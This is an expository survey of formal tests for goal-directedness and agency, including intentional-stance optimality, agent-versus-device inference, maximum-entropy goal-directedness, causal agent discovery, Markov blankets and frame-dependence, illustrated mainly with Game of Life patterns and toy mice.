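Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a full-sized language model, Gemma-2-9B, without knowing the hidden states in advance. Levinson found 13 groups of internal features whose activity might represent mixtures of hidden states. In five of them, the proposed mixture predicted the model's next-word probabilities better than any single feature did, and none of three randomly assembled control groups passed this test. Only one of the five qualified for a further test, in which Levinson tried to steer the model's writing by changing the mixture. That group scored 0.419, but one of the control groups scored 0.358, so the evidence that the model uses this mixture is weak.

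### Why a belief is not yet a goal

The networks that Shai and colleagues trained represent which hidden state of a process is likely, but their predictions have no effect on the process.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set separate requirements for attributing beliefs and goals to a system. To attribute beliefs, an observer must be able to interpret the system's internal states as probabilities about the outside world that change according to Bayes' rule. To attribute a goal as well, the observer must find a decision problem, with a hidden state and a reward, for which the system's actions are optimal given its beliefs.

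The coin in the box shows why the second requirement matters. Two new controllers could both track the probability that the coin is on 1. One holds when this probability is above 1/2, the other holds when it is below 1/2, and both reset otherwise. Given the same actions and readings, they have identical belief states, but the first tends to keep the coin on 1 and the second tends to keep it on 0. An analyst who decoded the belief state perfectly could not tell from it which controller was which.

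Adding the actions to the predictive model doesn't by itself identify a goal, because a reward that is the same for every outcome makes every action optimal. The analyst needs some way to rule out such empty goals. A system can also steer toward an outcome without having beliefs about it. For example, a cell in the bubble-sort row has no estimate of how orderly the whole row is.

Researchers who want to find goals inside neural networks therefore look for more than beliefs about the world. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes an agent's planned action sequences as well as its beliefs about its own location and its goal's location, and tests how the agent behaves when the environment changes. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for internal representations of the next sub-goal while a language model writes code. The representations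 it identifies can trigger the same sub-goal in a different programming language, which suggests that they encode what the code is meant to do and not just the next few words. In both cases, the researchers had a good idea of what the model was supposed to be doing, but nobody has a list of candidate goals to look for in a pattern that emerges from random debris on a Life board.

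## Which tests separate pursuing a goal from merely ending up somewhere?

Any behaviour is optimal for some goal, and every test for goals has to deal with this objection. The goal may be indifferent between all outcomes, or an observer may write it to fit, such as "do exactly what this system did". AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches around, which still maximises something. The forum post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* reports the researcher Rohin Shah's conclusion that, since not all behaviour is goal-directed, showing that a system maximises something does not show that it is goal-directed.

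To tell whether a system is pursuing a goal or merely ending up somewhere, some researchers favor explanations that give it a simple goal. Others ask how much a goal helps to predict the system's behavior, or exclude certain goals from the start. A different approach is to change the system's circumstances and see what it does.

### Every deterministic system is the best at something

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) turned the objection into a theorem. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The paper assumes that an observer already knows how the system responds to every possible sequence of inputs, which is also what an ε-transducer describes. The observer imagines an environment that receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings.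 At each step, the environment also registers a success or no success, but the system never receives that signal. The goal is to maximise the probability of at least one success.

The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs and goal together, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings. If no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed there, the observer may treat the system as an agent with those beliefs and that goal. Every system passes this test for some environment, such as one in which success never happens.

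A system passes a stricter test if there is an environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues report that a system passes if and only if it is deterministic, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* contains the proof. A system that acts at random is a mixture of deterministic systems, and its chance of success is an average of theirs. If that average is the highest chance possible, the deterministic systems in the mixture must reach it too, so the random system is not the only optimal one.

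Deterministic systems always pass because each one is uniquely optimal in some environment. For the clock that outputs 0101... whatever its input, one such environment offers a 1/2 chance of success at each step, but only while every output so far has matched the clock's. The clock eventually succeeds with probability 1. A device that first departs from the pattern at its fourth output gets only three chances, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8.

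This theorem undermines attempts to find agents in cellular automata by testing for optimality. The Game of Life's rule is deterministic, so any device an observer marks off on the board will count as optimal for something. McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and acknowledge that their framework cannot yet determine which goals are more natural than others.

The answer may lie in limits on what a system can remember or compute. In one version of a standard puzzle, a driver must take the second of two identical exits to get home, but she can't remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns, she takes the wrong exit, and if she never turns, she misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gets her home a quarter of the time, which is the best she can do. When memory is limited, a random system can therefore be uniquely optimal, so unique optimality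 no longer implies determinism.

In their framework, an optimal system can also appear to have the wrong beliefs. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. Its first step succeeds 90% of the time and leads to world X, where action A would bring another success. Otherwise it leads to world Y, where only action B brings success. The system cannot tell which world it is in, but it should always choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer who expects it to choose the best action for the more likely world would call this a mistake. McGregor and colleagues show that the beliefs the observer attributes to the system stay consistent if the observer updates them as though no success had yet occurred.

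### Preferring simple goals

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, needed a way to rank goals for an ethical purpose. Preference utilitarianism holds that people should act so as to satisfy preferences overall, and Oesterheld wanted to define it for a world that consists only of a cellular automaton. Nothing in such a world indicates which patterns have preferences, so the definition had to assign them to any pattern at all. It does so with Bayes' theorem:

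P(goal | pattern) = P(pattern | goal) × P(goal) / P(pattern)

The first term on the right is the probability that an imaginary, roughly rational designer with this goal would have put this pattern in this place at this time. Oesterheld treats "the pattern has this goal" and "someone with this goal chose the pattern" as the same hypothesis.

A patch of two by two cells on an otherwise empty Life board makes a small example. It has 2⁴ = 16 possible fillings. Four live cells form a block, which never changes. Three live cells turn into a block after one step, and two or fewer die at once. If the designer picks at random among the fillings that achieve a goal, the probabilities are:

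| Designer's goal | Fillings that achieve it | Chance of choosing the block | Chance of choosing one particular live cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all outcomes equal) | 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| End with a block | 5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| End with an empty board | 11 | 0 | 1/11 |

If the three goals are equally likely beforehand, finding a block raises the probability that the goal was to end with a block to 76%. Finding a single live cell raises the probability that the goal was to end with an empty board to only 59%, because most fillings lead there anyway. Oesterheld makes the same point about entropy. Nearly everything increases it, so people do not usually count increasing it as anyone's preference.

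A designer whose goal was tailored to the observed filling, such as "this exact cell live now and the other three dead", would choose that filling with probability 1. To offset this advantage, Oesterheld suggests a prior that favours goals with short descriptions, much as AIXI favours simple environments. Specifying one of the 16 fillings takes 4 extra bits, which divides the goal's prior probability by 2⁴ = 16. The tailored goal then scores 1 × 1/16, the same as having no goal. Oesterheld therefore expects that, for meaningless patterns, only constant goals will get a high probability, and these make no difference to any decision.

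The weak point is the priors, which Oesterheld calls "ultimately subjective". The example also shows that a pattern can score well by doing nothing, because the block only had to persist on an empty board. Oesterheld informally suggests putting a strange organism in different environments and seeing what it does to them. That test would be much harder for a block to pass.

### Agents against devices

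A test that only compares goals with one another cannot conclude that a system is better described without any. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore added a rival type of explanation. A device is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, while an agent is described by what it optimises. The observer starts with even odds and updates them on a recording:

P(agent | recording) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d)

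Here *M*ₐ is the probability of the recorded outputs averaged over all the agent hypotheses, and *M*_d is the same for the device hypotheses.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move from its last move and whatever was in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves each, so there are 4²⁴, or more than 10¹⁴, deterministic devices. An agent headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route but made occasional mistakes. The numbers below are −ln *M* for each explanation, so lower is better, and a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7:

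| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Changed balloons midway | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Made 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

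For the straight path, the gap of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle that took nearly twice as long as necessary still counted as an agent, so the method does not require an agent to be efficient.

Other verdicts depend heavily on which kinds of agent Orseau and colleagues considered. The triangle that changed its destination counted as an agent only because they used a model in which goals can switch. With a fixed goal, the agent explanation scored 92.1 and lost. The triangle that turned at walls couldn't be classified as an agent that avoids walls, because that goal wasn't on the list.

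The random path shows a different limitation. The posterior probability only compares the two explanations, so it can be high for one even when both are bad. The method gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, but assigning equal probability to each of the four moves would have scored 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, better than either explanation.

The objection about goals tailored to fit the behaviour does not arise when there are only four candidate goals. Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version that considers every computable device and every computable goal, giving each a weight of 2^(−ℓ) if its description is ℓ bits long. This creates a new difficulty, because a device's program can contain a complete planner together with a goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of the planner to the description, however much evidence accumulates. They propose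 also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But if the time agents spend planning is not penalised, everything may look like an agent, so they suggest penalising agents too, for instance by doubling the length counted for a goal.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) identifies a further weakness of relying on simplicity. Suppose a mouse always walks away from cheese. It may want to avoid cheese and be good at it, or it may want cheese and choose the worst move every time. The second explanation reverses both the goal and the planning, so it predicts the same behaviour, and it takes almost no more description than the first. An observer therefore needs a reason other than simplicity to assume that the mouse is competent.

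### How much does a goal improve prediction?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. The score, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is how much better an observer can predict the system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

The assumption needs a model of what pursuing a goal looks like at every level of skill. For each level of expected utility that a system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that reaches it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and the skill. For a single decision *d* after an observation *s*, that behaviour has the form

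π\*(*d* | *s*) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of *d* given *s*)

where β is 0 for random choice and grows with skill. If π is the system's real behaviour, its score for a goal *U* is

MEG(π) = max over π\* of E[ Σ ( ln π\*(*D* | what the system observed) − ln(1 / number of options) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions *D*, the average E is over what the system actually does, and π\* ranges over every level of skill.

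In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting model gives moving towards the cheese a probability of 80%, which requires β = ln 2. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

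A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure includes negative values of β. MacDermott and colleagues point out that giving systems that do worse than chance a negative score would fix this.

The measure handles both forms of the objection. A constant goal predicts behaviour no better than random guessing, so it always scores 0, as does any goal that the system cannot affect. To guard against goals tailored to the system's behaviour, the analyst chooses some target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and considers only goals defined on those. If the targets included the system's own actions, every deterministic system would get the maximum score, as in McGregor and colleagues' theorem.

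*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) tests the measure with a mouse on a grid where every route ends in a black hole, a pure case of merely ending up somewhere. If all that matters is where the mouse ends up, every behaviour does equally well and the score is correctly 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the result depends on how the analyst models the situation. They have a point, since the mouse's choices would matter if the goal were to reach the black hole quickly.

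They also ask how an observer could tell the goal of eating cheese from the goal of eating this particular cheese, or of eating it now and not later. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues bears this out. They computed the best route across a windy grid with a cliff along one edge, and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. They then scored the route against the goal it was really for, and against whichever goal a neural network found to fit best:

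| Squares in the goal | Score for the real goal | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real goal fell by about half, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The other score stayed high because the best route always led to the nearest squares, so a narrower goal explained that route better. An analyst who didn't know the real goal would have chosen one that was too narrow. In the first row, the network's search scored lower than the real goal because it can miss the best goal.

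Means and ends are equally hard to tell apart. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects a distant outcome only through an intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the outcome. An analyst can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome, but the score alone doesn't show whether the system is pursuing the intermediate variable or the outcome.

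Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that we can measure only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues already accept this and call their definition relative. An analyst can still use the scores to compare patterns if the targets and the environment stay fixed.

A more serious problem for a detector is that the measure's baseline is random behaviour. The mouse that always succeeds copies the position of the cheese, as the follower in the previous section copied its target. If a lamp lights whenever the output of a wire matches its input, the wire also scores 0.69 for lighting the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues' measure can therefore distinguish the wire from a coin toss but not from the mouse. They suggest that a system's behaviour under interventions might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit.

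### Robustness and retargetability in the Game of Life

Researchers have made two of Alex Flint's grades for optimizing systems, robustness and retargetability, precise for the Game of Life.

A finite pattern *p* plays the role of the agent, and a context *c* is the rest of the board. A mask marks the hole in the context where the pattern goes, normally the pattern's live cells and a border one cell wide. Each board has only one future, but we can still ask what the pattern would do elsewhere by placing it in different contexts. A target *P* is a set of boards.

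- **Robustness:** *p* is robust for *P* within a set of contexts *C* if, for every context in *C*, the board with *p* placed in it eventually reaches *P*.
- **Retargetability:** *p* is retargetable for a set of targets if there is one set of contexts *C* such that, for each target, some small change to *p* gives a pattern that is robust for that target within *C*.

A context can contain a glider that will hit the pattern 50 steps later, so nobody has to disturb the board partway through.

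| Pattern | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block | It stays where it is but produces nothing more specific, and a collision can easily destroy it. | not an optimizing system |
| Glider | A collision can redirect it, and it does not return to its old path. | not an optimizing system |
| Eater | It consumes gliders that come towards it and ends up alone on the board. | robust |
| Glider gun (fires a stream of gliders) | Rotating it sends the gliders into a different quarter of the board. | retargetable for four targets |

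The empty board was at first counted as an optimizing system too, because a few isolated live cells soon die and leave it empty again. This claim was withdrawn because the same argument would make every finite pattern an optimizing system. For example, if a lone live cell is placed far from a block, the cell dies after one step and only the block remains. The objection about trivial goals therefore also applies to intervention tests if recovering from such weak disturbances is enough to pass.

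Even a glider meets the formal definition of robustness if the only context is an empty board and the target is "a glider somewhere". Every pattern meets it if the target is "any board". The verdicts in the table therefore depend on how varied the contexts are and how narrow the target is. The researchers considered measuring size by the number of boards, the number of live cells, or the length of the shortest description, but did not settle on a measure or on what counts as a small change.

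Retargetability and robustness may conflict. Enthusiasts of Conway's Game of Life can build a Turing machine, a general-purpose computer with a tape, and retarget it by changing the input on the tape. But a stray glider could also change the tape, so the machine is not robust in contexts that contain such gliders.

An eater passes the robustness test in much the same way that a ball in a valley passes Flint's test. A glider gun is retargetable because someone else can rotate it. Neither pattern changes its behaviour when that behaviour stops having its usual effect.

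### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would switch to a different decision rule if its choices had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. The paper uses this example to criticise Orseau and colleagues' method, which considers only what a system does and may classify such accidental success as agency.

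Their main example is a mouse on ice. It stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q*. The chance of getting the cheese by choosing right is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so the best choice depends on both numbers:

| *p* (goes where it chose) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
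|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

In the first row, always going right is the best a mouse can do, but a clockwork toy that can only go right would do just as well. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing *p* or *q*. The mouse needs many trials to discover the change, so the experimenter keeps the new setting and observes what the mouse does once it has stopped learning.

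Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. Each ordinary variable, such as the mouse's choice, its position or whether it gets the cheese, has a second variable that sets how the first depends on its causes. They call this second variable a mechanism. Here the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness *p* and the cheese distribution *q*. The procedure has four steps:

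1. Take each pair of variables, mechanisms included. Hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, cut off the effects of the first mechanism's variable on everything downstream. Check whether the second mechanism still responds to the first.
3. Restore those effects, then cut off the downstream effects of the second mechanism's variable. Check whether the response disappears.
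4. If an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at its start as a goal and the one at its end as a decision. Decisions and goals that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

In the mouse example, the experimenter finds arrows from both *p* and *q* to the decision rule. The arrow from *q* passes both checks, because getting the cheese has no further effects to cut off, and the mouse stops responding to *q* if its choice no longer affects where it goes. The arrow from *p* fails the first check, because a mouse whose position no longer affects its chance of cheese has no reason to respond to how slippery the ice is. So the procedure identifies cheese as the goal and position as only a means to it, a distinction that MacDermott and colleagues' measure cannot make.

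The wire fails this test because it would go on copying its input even if someone rewired the lamp to light when the wire's output and input differ. A thermostat fails for the same reason. If its heater were changed to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the people who designed the thermostat would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of training a program by trial and error as an agent, but generally not the finished program, which no longer learns.

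By that reasoning, the evolved majority classifiers described earlier are not agents. If the researchers had rewarded rules for finding the minority, an existing classifier would not have changed, but the genetic algorithm would have produced a different one. The self-sorting numbers are not agents either, since their rules for when to swap stay the same whatever a swap does to the row. But a system whose cells follow a fixed rule can still contain an agent, because a computer built in Life could run a learning program that adapts while the rule for the cells stays the same.

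Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct decisions, goals and agents under five demanding assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally after every change and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, criticise that paper for leaving open what makes a variable a mechanism. They show that the same mouse can appear in a causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the model that has them. They also object that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer. Both criticisms are fair, but it is still the best of these tests for distinguishing pursuit from accident, because it is the only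 one that requires the system to change what it does when its old behaviour would no longer work.

### What the tests need before they can start

All of these methods start from something that an undesigned system does not provide. Structure-finding tools such as local causal states and ε-transducers could supply some of it:

| Test | What the analyst must supply | What structure-finding tools could contribute |
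|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld's probabilities | a pattern, priors over goals, a model of rational choice | candidate patterns, such as particles |
| Agents against devices | inputs and outputs, device models, candidate goals, a model of the environment | a device model |
| McGregor and colleagues' optimality | the response to every possible input | the whole response, if the inputs were varied enough |
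| Maximum-entropy goal-directedness | decisions, targets, a way to try out other behaviours in the environment | candidate decisions and targets |
| Robustness and retargetability | a pattern, contexts, targets, a measure of size, permitted changes | candidate patterns and common end states |
| Kenton and colleagues' procedure | variables with their mechanisms, the ability to change each one | candidate variables |

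The tools are most useful for the agent-and-device comparison. An ε-transducer is a minimal description of a system as a device, so it would be fair to compare it with a description of the system as pursuing a goal. If a pattern's transducer needed thousands of states while a short goal predicted the same outputs, that would be good evidence for describing the pattern as an agent. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaGo, whose network for choosing moves is a huge list of numbers when described as a device but is easy to describe as trying to win at Go.

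Candidate goals are harder to find. If an analyst takes them from the states that a system tends to reach in a recording, the list will include every state where the system merely ends up and omit any goal that it pursued without success. The choice of variables is also a problem, since whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, on which others the analyst includes.

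Intervening in a simulated cellular automaton is easy, since anyone can edit the board and run it again. But Kenton and colleagues' procedure needs an intervention that changes what a candidate's actions do without changing the candidate. The experimenter would have to rearrange the candidate's surroundings, for example by placing a pattern in the path of its gliders so that a glider that used to open a gate now closes it. Editing the automaton's rule would not work, because the candidate's cells follow the same rule and the edit would probably destroy the candidate.

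## Does the answer depend on where the observer draws the boundary?

An experimenter who wants to rearrange a candidate agent's surroundings without changing the candidate must first decide which cells belong to it. In a cellular automaton, a fixed list of cells won't work because patterns can move. After four steps, a Life glider has moved one cell diagonally, and only one of its five live cells overlaps its original position. After eight steps, none do. The experimenter therefore has to define the candidate as a pattern through time and decide when that pattern continues and when it has ended.

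### Which disturbances does a glider survive?

In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) work out exactly when a glider ends. They count the dead cells that touch the five live ones as part of the glider, because the live cells need dead neighbours in order to change in the right way. A glider then has 16 possible configurations, because it alternates between two shapes as it moves, each in four orientations and two mirror-image versions.

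Another 24 cells surround the glider, and there are 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways to fill them. Randall Beer had earlier tried all of them. One of the glider's two shapes was still a glider a step later in 72,440 cases (0.43%), and the other in 22,496 (0.13%). The fillings a glider survives belong to six classes. Every filling in a class has the same effect on a given glider, and some classes change its direction.

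Surviving one step is a lenient test. Beer also started the sturdier shape in each of its 72,440 survivable surroundings, on an otherwise empty board, and let the rule run. A glider remained after two steps in 4,458 cases and after five steps in 2,362.

Beer and colleagues later derived the limits of the glider's survival from the dependencies between its cells, without trying each case. They acknowledge that the result is still "partially observer dependent". They treat any disruption of the glider's organisation as its end, even if a glider re-forms immediately, and a more lenient rule would move the limits. Under the strict rule, an eater also dies each time it consumes a glider and is replaced by an identical eater, although people usually say that it repairs itself.

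### Finding patterns by how their parts depend on one another

Beer's analysis starts with a known pattern, but a detector has to find the patterns itself. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016), in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, describe three difficulties, using living organisms as their model. An organism replaces its material, so an analyst cannot track it as a fixed set of particles. It also moves, so an analyst cannot track it as a fixed region. With different initial conditions, it might have been somewhere else, so no single division into agent and environment works for every run.

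They define a pattern as particular values at particular cells and times, and score how strongly its parts depend on one another:

evidence for integration = log [ Pr(whole pattern) / (Pr(part 1) × Pr(part 2) × ...) ]

A pattern is integrated if this score is positive for every way of dividing it into parts. Suppose coin B always copies coin A, and coin C is independent of both. The chance that all three show heads is 1/4, compared with 1/8 for three unrelated coins, so dividing the pattern into single coins gives a score of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. But if the parts are the pair AB and the coin C, the score is log₂ [ (1/4) / (1/2 × 1/2) ] = 0. The three coins are therefore not an integrated pattern, though A and B alone are.

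Biehl and colleagues tried a simpler version on a four-by-four Life board with wraparound edges. They scored only the division into single cells, a test that the three coins would pass. A board that stayed blank for three steps scored 4.9, and the highest-scoring sequence of boards scored 85.4. In a run with a moving pattern, they searched for the best choice of 14 cells at each step. The chosen cells changed as the pattern moved, and they scored 54.4 in total. When the team shifted the starting board down by one cell, the original choice of cells scored 39.8, while the same choice shifted down by one cell scored 54.4 again.

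That last result was guaranteed, because every cell on a wrapped board follows the same rule. It shows that the score isn't tied to fixed cells, but it doesn't show that the score detects anything like an agent. The team had hoped to pick out familiar Life patterns, but found the board too small and called the results inconclusive. The method is also meant to count rocks and crystals as integrated patterns, with later tests for perception, action and goals. The score still depends on a choice by the analyst, because its probabilities assume that every starting board is equally likely. Biehl and Polani later left the criterion open, so an analyst can apply their definitions of action and perception to entities chosen by this method or by one like Beer's.

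### Markov blankets

Another approach is to look for the boundary first. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once an observer knows the blanket's values, the inside gives no further information about the outside:

Pr(inside, outside | blanket) = Pr(inside | blanket) × Pr(outside | blanket)

Karl Friston and others divide the Markov blanket into sensory variables, through which the outside affects the inside, and active variables, through which the inside affects the outside. If a detector could find these variables, it could treat them as the inputs and outputs that no designer has specified.

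Markov blankets are easy, perhaps too easy, to find in a cellular automaton. Suppose the cells of a Game of Life board start with independent random values, and an observer draws a closed wall around a patch. A wall one cell thick does not work as a blanket, because each wall cell's next value depends on cells on both sides. Under the hat rule, for example, a student who wears a hat to the next class has exactly one neighbour wearing one now. Anyone who knows she will wear a hat and can see her left neighbour can therefore work out whether her right neighbour is wearing one. In the same way, knowing the wall's next values links the two sides instead of separating them.

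If the wall is two cells thick, no wall cell touches both sides, so the inside and outside are independent given the wall's complete history. But an observer can draw such a wall around a glider, a heap of debris or empty space, so its existence is not evidence of an agent.

Even this wall leaks if the observer knows only its present state. Suppose a glider gun inside has been firing gliders through it. Between shots the wall may be empty, yet the positions of the gliders outside still reveal how far the gun is through its firing cycle. Physical boundaries leak as well, and an agent with a perfectly sealed one could not learn about its surroundings. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) therefore discusses "soft blankets", which are not completely sealed. One way to make this precise is to allow a small leak, ε:

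I(inside; outside | blanket) ≤ ε

I is the information, in bits, that the inside and outside still share when the blanket is known. It is 1 bit in the example with the hats. The analyst has to choose ε. If ε is too small, a search may merge two things that merely interact a lot, and if ε is too large, a search may split one thing in two.

Bruineberg and colleagues accuse researchers of confusing Markov blankets, a statistical tool for simplifying inference, with the real boundaries of things. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the tool and the boundary are the same construct in different mathematical settings. The wall on the Life board supports the critics, since the independence is real but the wall is only a line the observer drew.

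Raja and colleagues object that some interesting systems, such as candle flames, have no Markov blanket. *One person's modus ponens* replies that as the number of variables grows, essentially all systems have one in the appropriate sense. If so, the objection fails, but finding a blanket barely helps a detector distinguish goal-directed systems from others. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes the difficulty with flames and organisms to an earlier focus on static blankets and proposes boundaries that move. This would help a detector track gliders, but not rule out debris that also has a blanket.

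Friston makes the stronger claim, in his free energy principle, that the inside of a Markov blanket appears to encode probabilities about the outside. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) found that three of the six steps in one published argument for this claim do not hold. Even *A Matter of Time* (2026), which uses Markov blankets in its theory of agency, does not claim that having one makes a system an agent.

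### Is agency relative to a frame?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the boundary is only one of several choices behind any judgment about agency. It claims that each of four commonly cited conditions for agency depends on a commitment the observer could have made differently. Together these commitments form a reference frame.

| Condition for agency | What the observer must choose | Example |
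|---|---|---|
| It is separate from its surroundings | where the boundary lies | A stick can count as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings. |
| It is the source of its actions | which causal variables to include | Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds different agents in different causal models. |
| It has a goal | what makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°". |
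| It adapts its behaviour to the goal | which changes count as adapting | A fixed table of responses gives different outputs for different inputs, but the table never changes. |

This is a philosophical argument. Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof, and the question of how to choose a frame, to later work. But a small device is enough to show that the problem is real.

The device has one output, 0 or 1, which is connected to a lamp. With straight wiring, the lamp lights when the output is 1. With crossed wiring, it lights when the output is 0. After each step, the device keeps its output if the lamp was lit and changes it if the lamp was dark. Here someone crosses the wires after the third step:

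```
step               1 2 3 4 5 6
wiring             s s s x x x    (s = straight, x = crossed)
output             0 1 1 1 0 0
lamp (1 = lit)     0 1 1 0 1 1
```

The device is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition if crossing the wires makes it switch to a different decision rule. One observer treats the device's current setting, either "output 1" or "output 0", as its decision rule. Crossing the wires changed that rule from "output 1" to "output 0", so this observer concludes that the device is an agent.

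Another observer includes the previous output and the previous state of the lamp as inputs. The decision rule is then "repeat the last output if the lamp was lit, otherwise change it". This rule is the same before and after the wires were crossed, so for this observer the device is not an agent. The two observers agree about every output and every flash of the lamp, and disagree only about whether the stored setting is part of the rule or an input to it.

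Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. They propose a measurable requirement instead, that an agent must be a Class III system, meaning one whose processing rule changes through its own activity. Class I systems react without memory, and Class II systems have memory but process inputs by a fixed rule.

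This doesn't avoid the problem, because the lamp device is in Class III for the first observer and Class II for the second. Kagan and colleagues have a similar problem. They list the classical on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for on/off. Their requirement may still be useful for comparing systems once everyone has agreed on the variables.

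### What the observer cannot choose

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) make the limits on an observer's freedom precise for deterministic systems in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. The observer picks a "good set" of joint states of the agent and its environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty part of the good set is one the system never leaves after starting there. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can then consistently interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives inputs.

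An observer may propose any goal for the lamp device, but the device's behaviour rules some of them out. Suppose success means that the lamp is lit. This happens when the output is 1 and the wiring is straight, or when the output is 0 and the wiring is crossed. Once the system reaches either state, it stays there unless someone touches the wires, so the device is a good regulator. An observer can interpret it as believing that the wiring is straight when it outputs 1 and crossed when it outputs 0. But if success means that the lamp is dark, the device is not a good regulator, because the lamp is always lit on the step after a dark one.

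Under the theorem, even a doorstop can be interpreted as having a belief, which never changes because the doorstop has only one state. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial interpretation and suggest that a serious one requires an agent to be more "intertwined" with its environment, an idea they have not yet formalised. They conclude that the observer chooses the boundary, the goal and the account of how the agent achieves it, but that the patterns in the dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real.

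### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical. They criticise measures based on behaviour and also doubt that anyone can find goals by looking inside a system, because very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the system that pursues it. For example, a mouse searching for cheese may be aware only of searching for something yellow.

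To support this, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clouds of points. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals are not encoded in a system, since a different method of reading the weights might have succeeded. Testing the networks on points from both tasks might also have shown which task each had learned. The networks also only sorted points into two groups, which is very different from pursuing an outcome.

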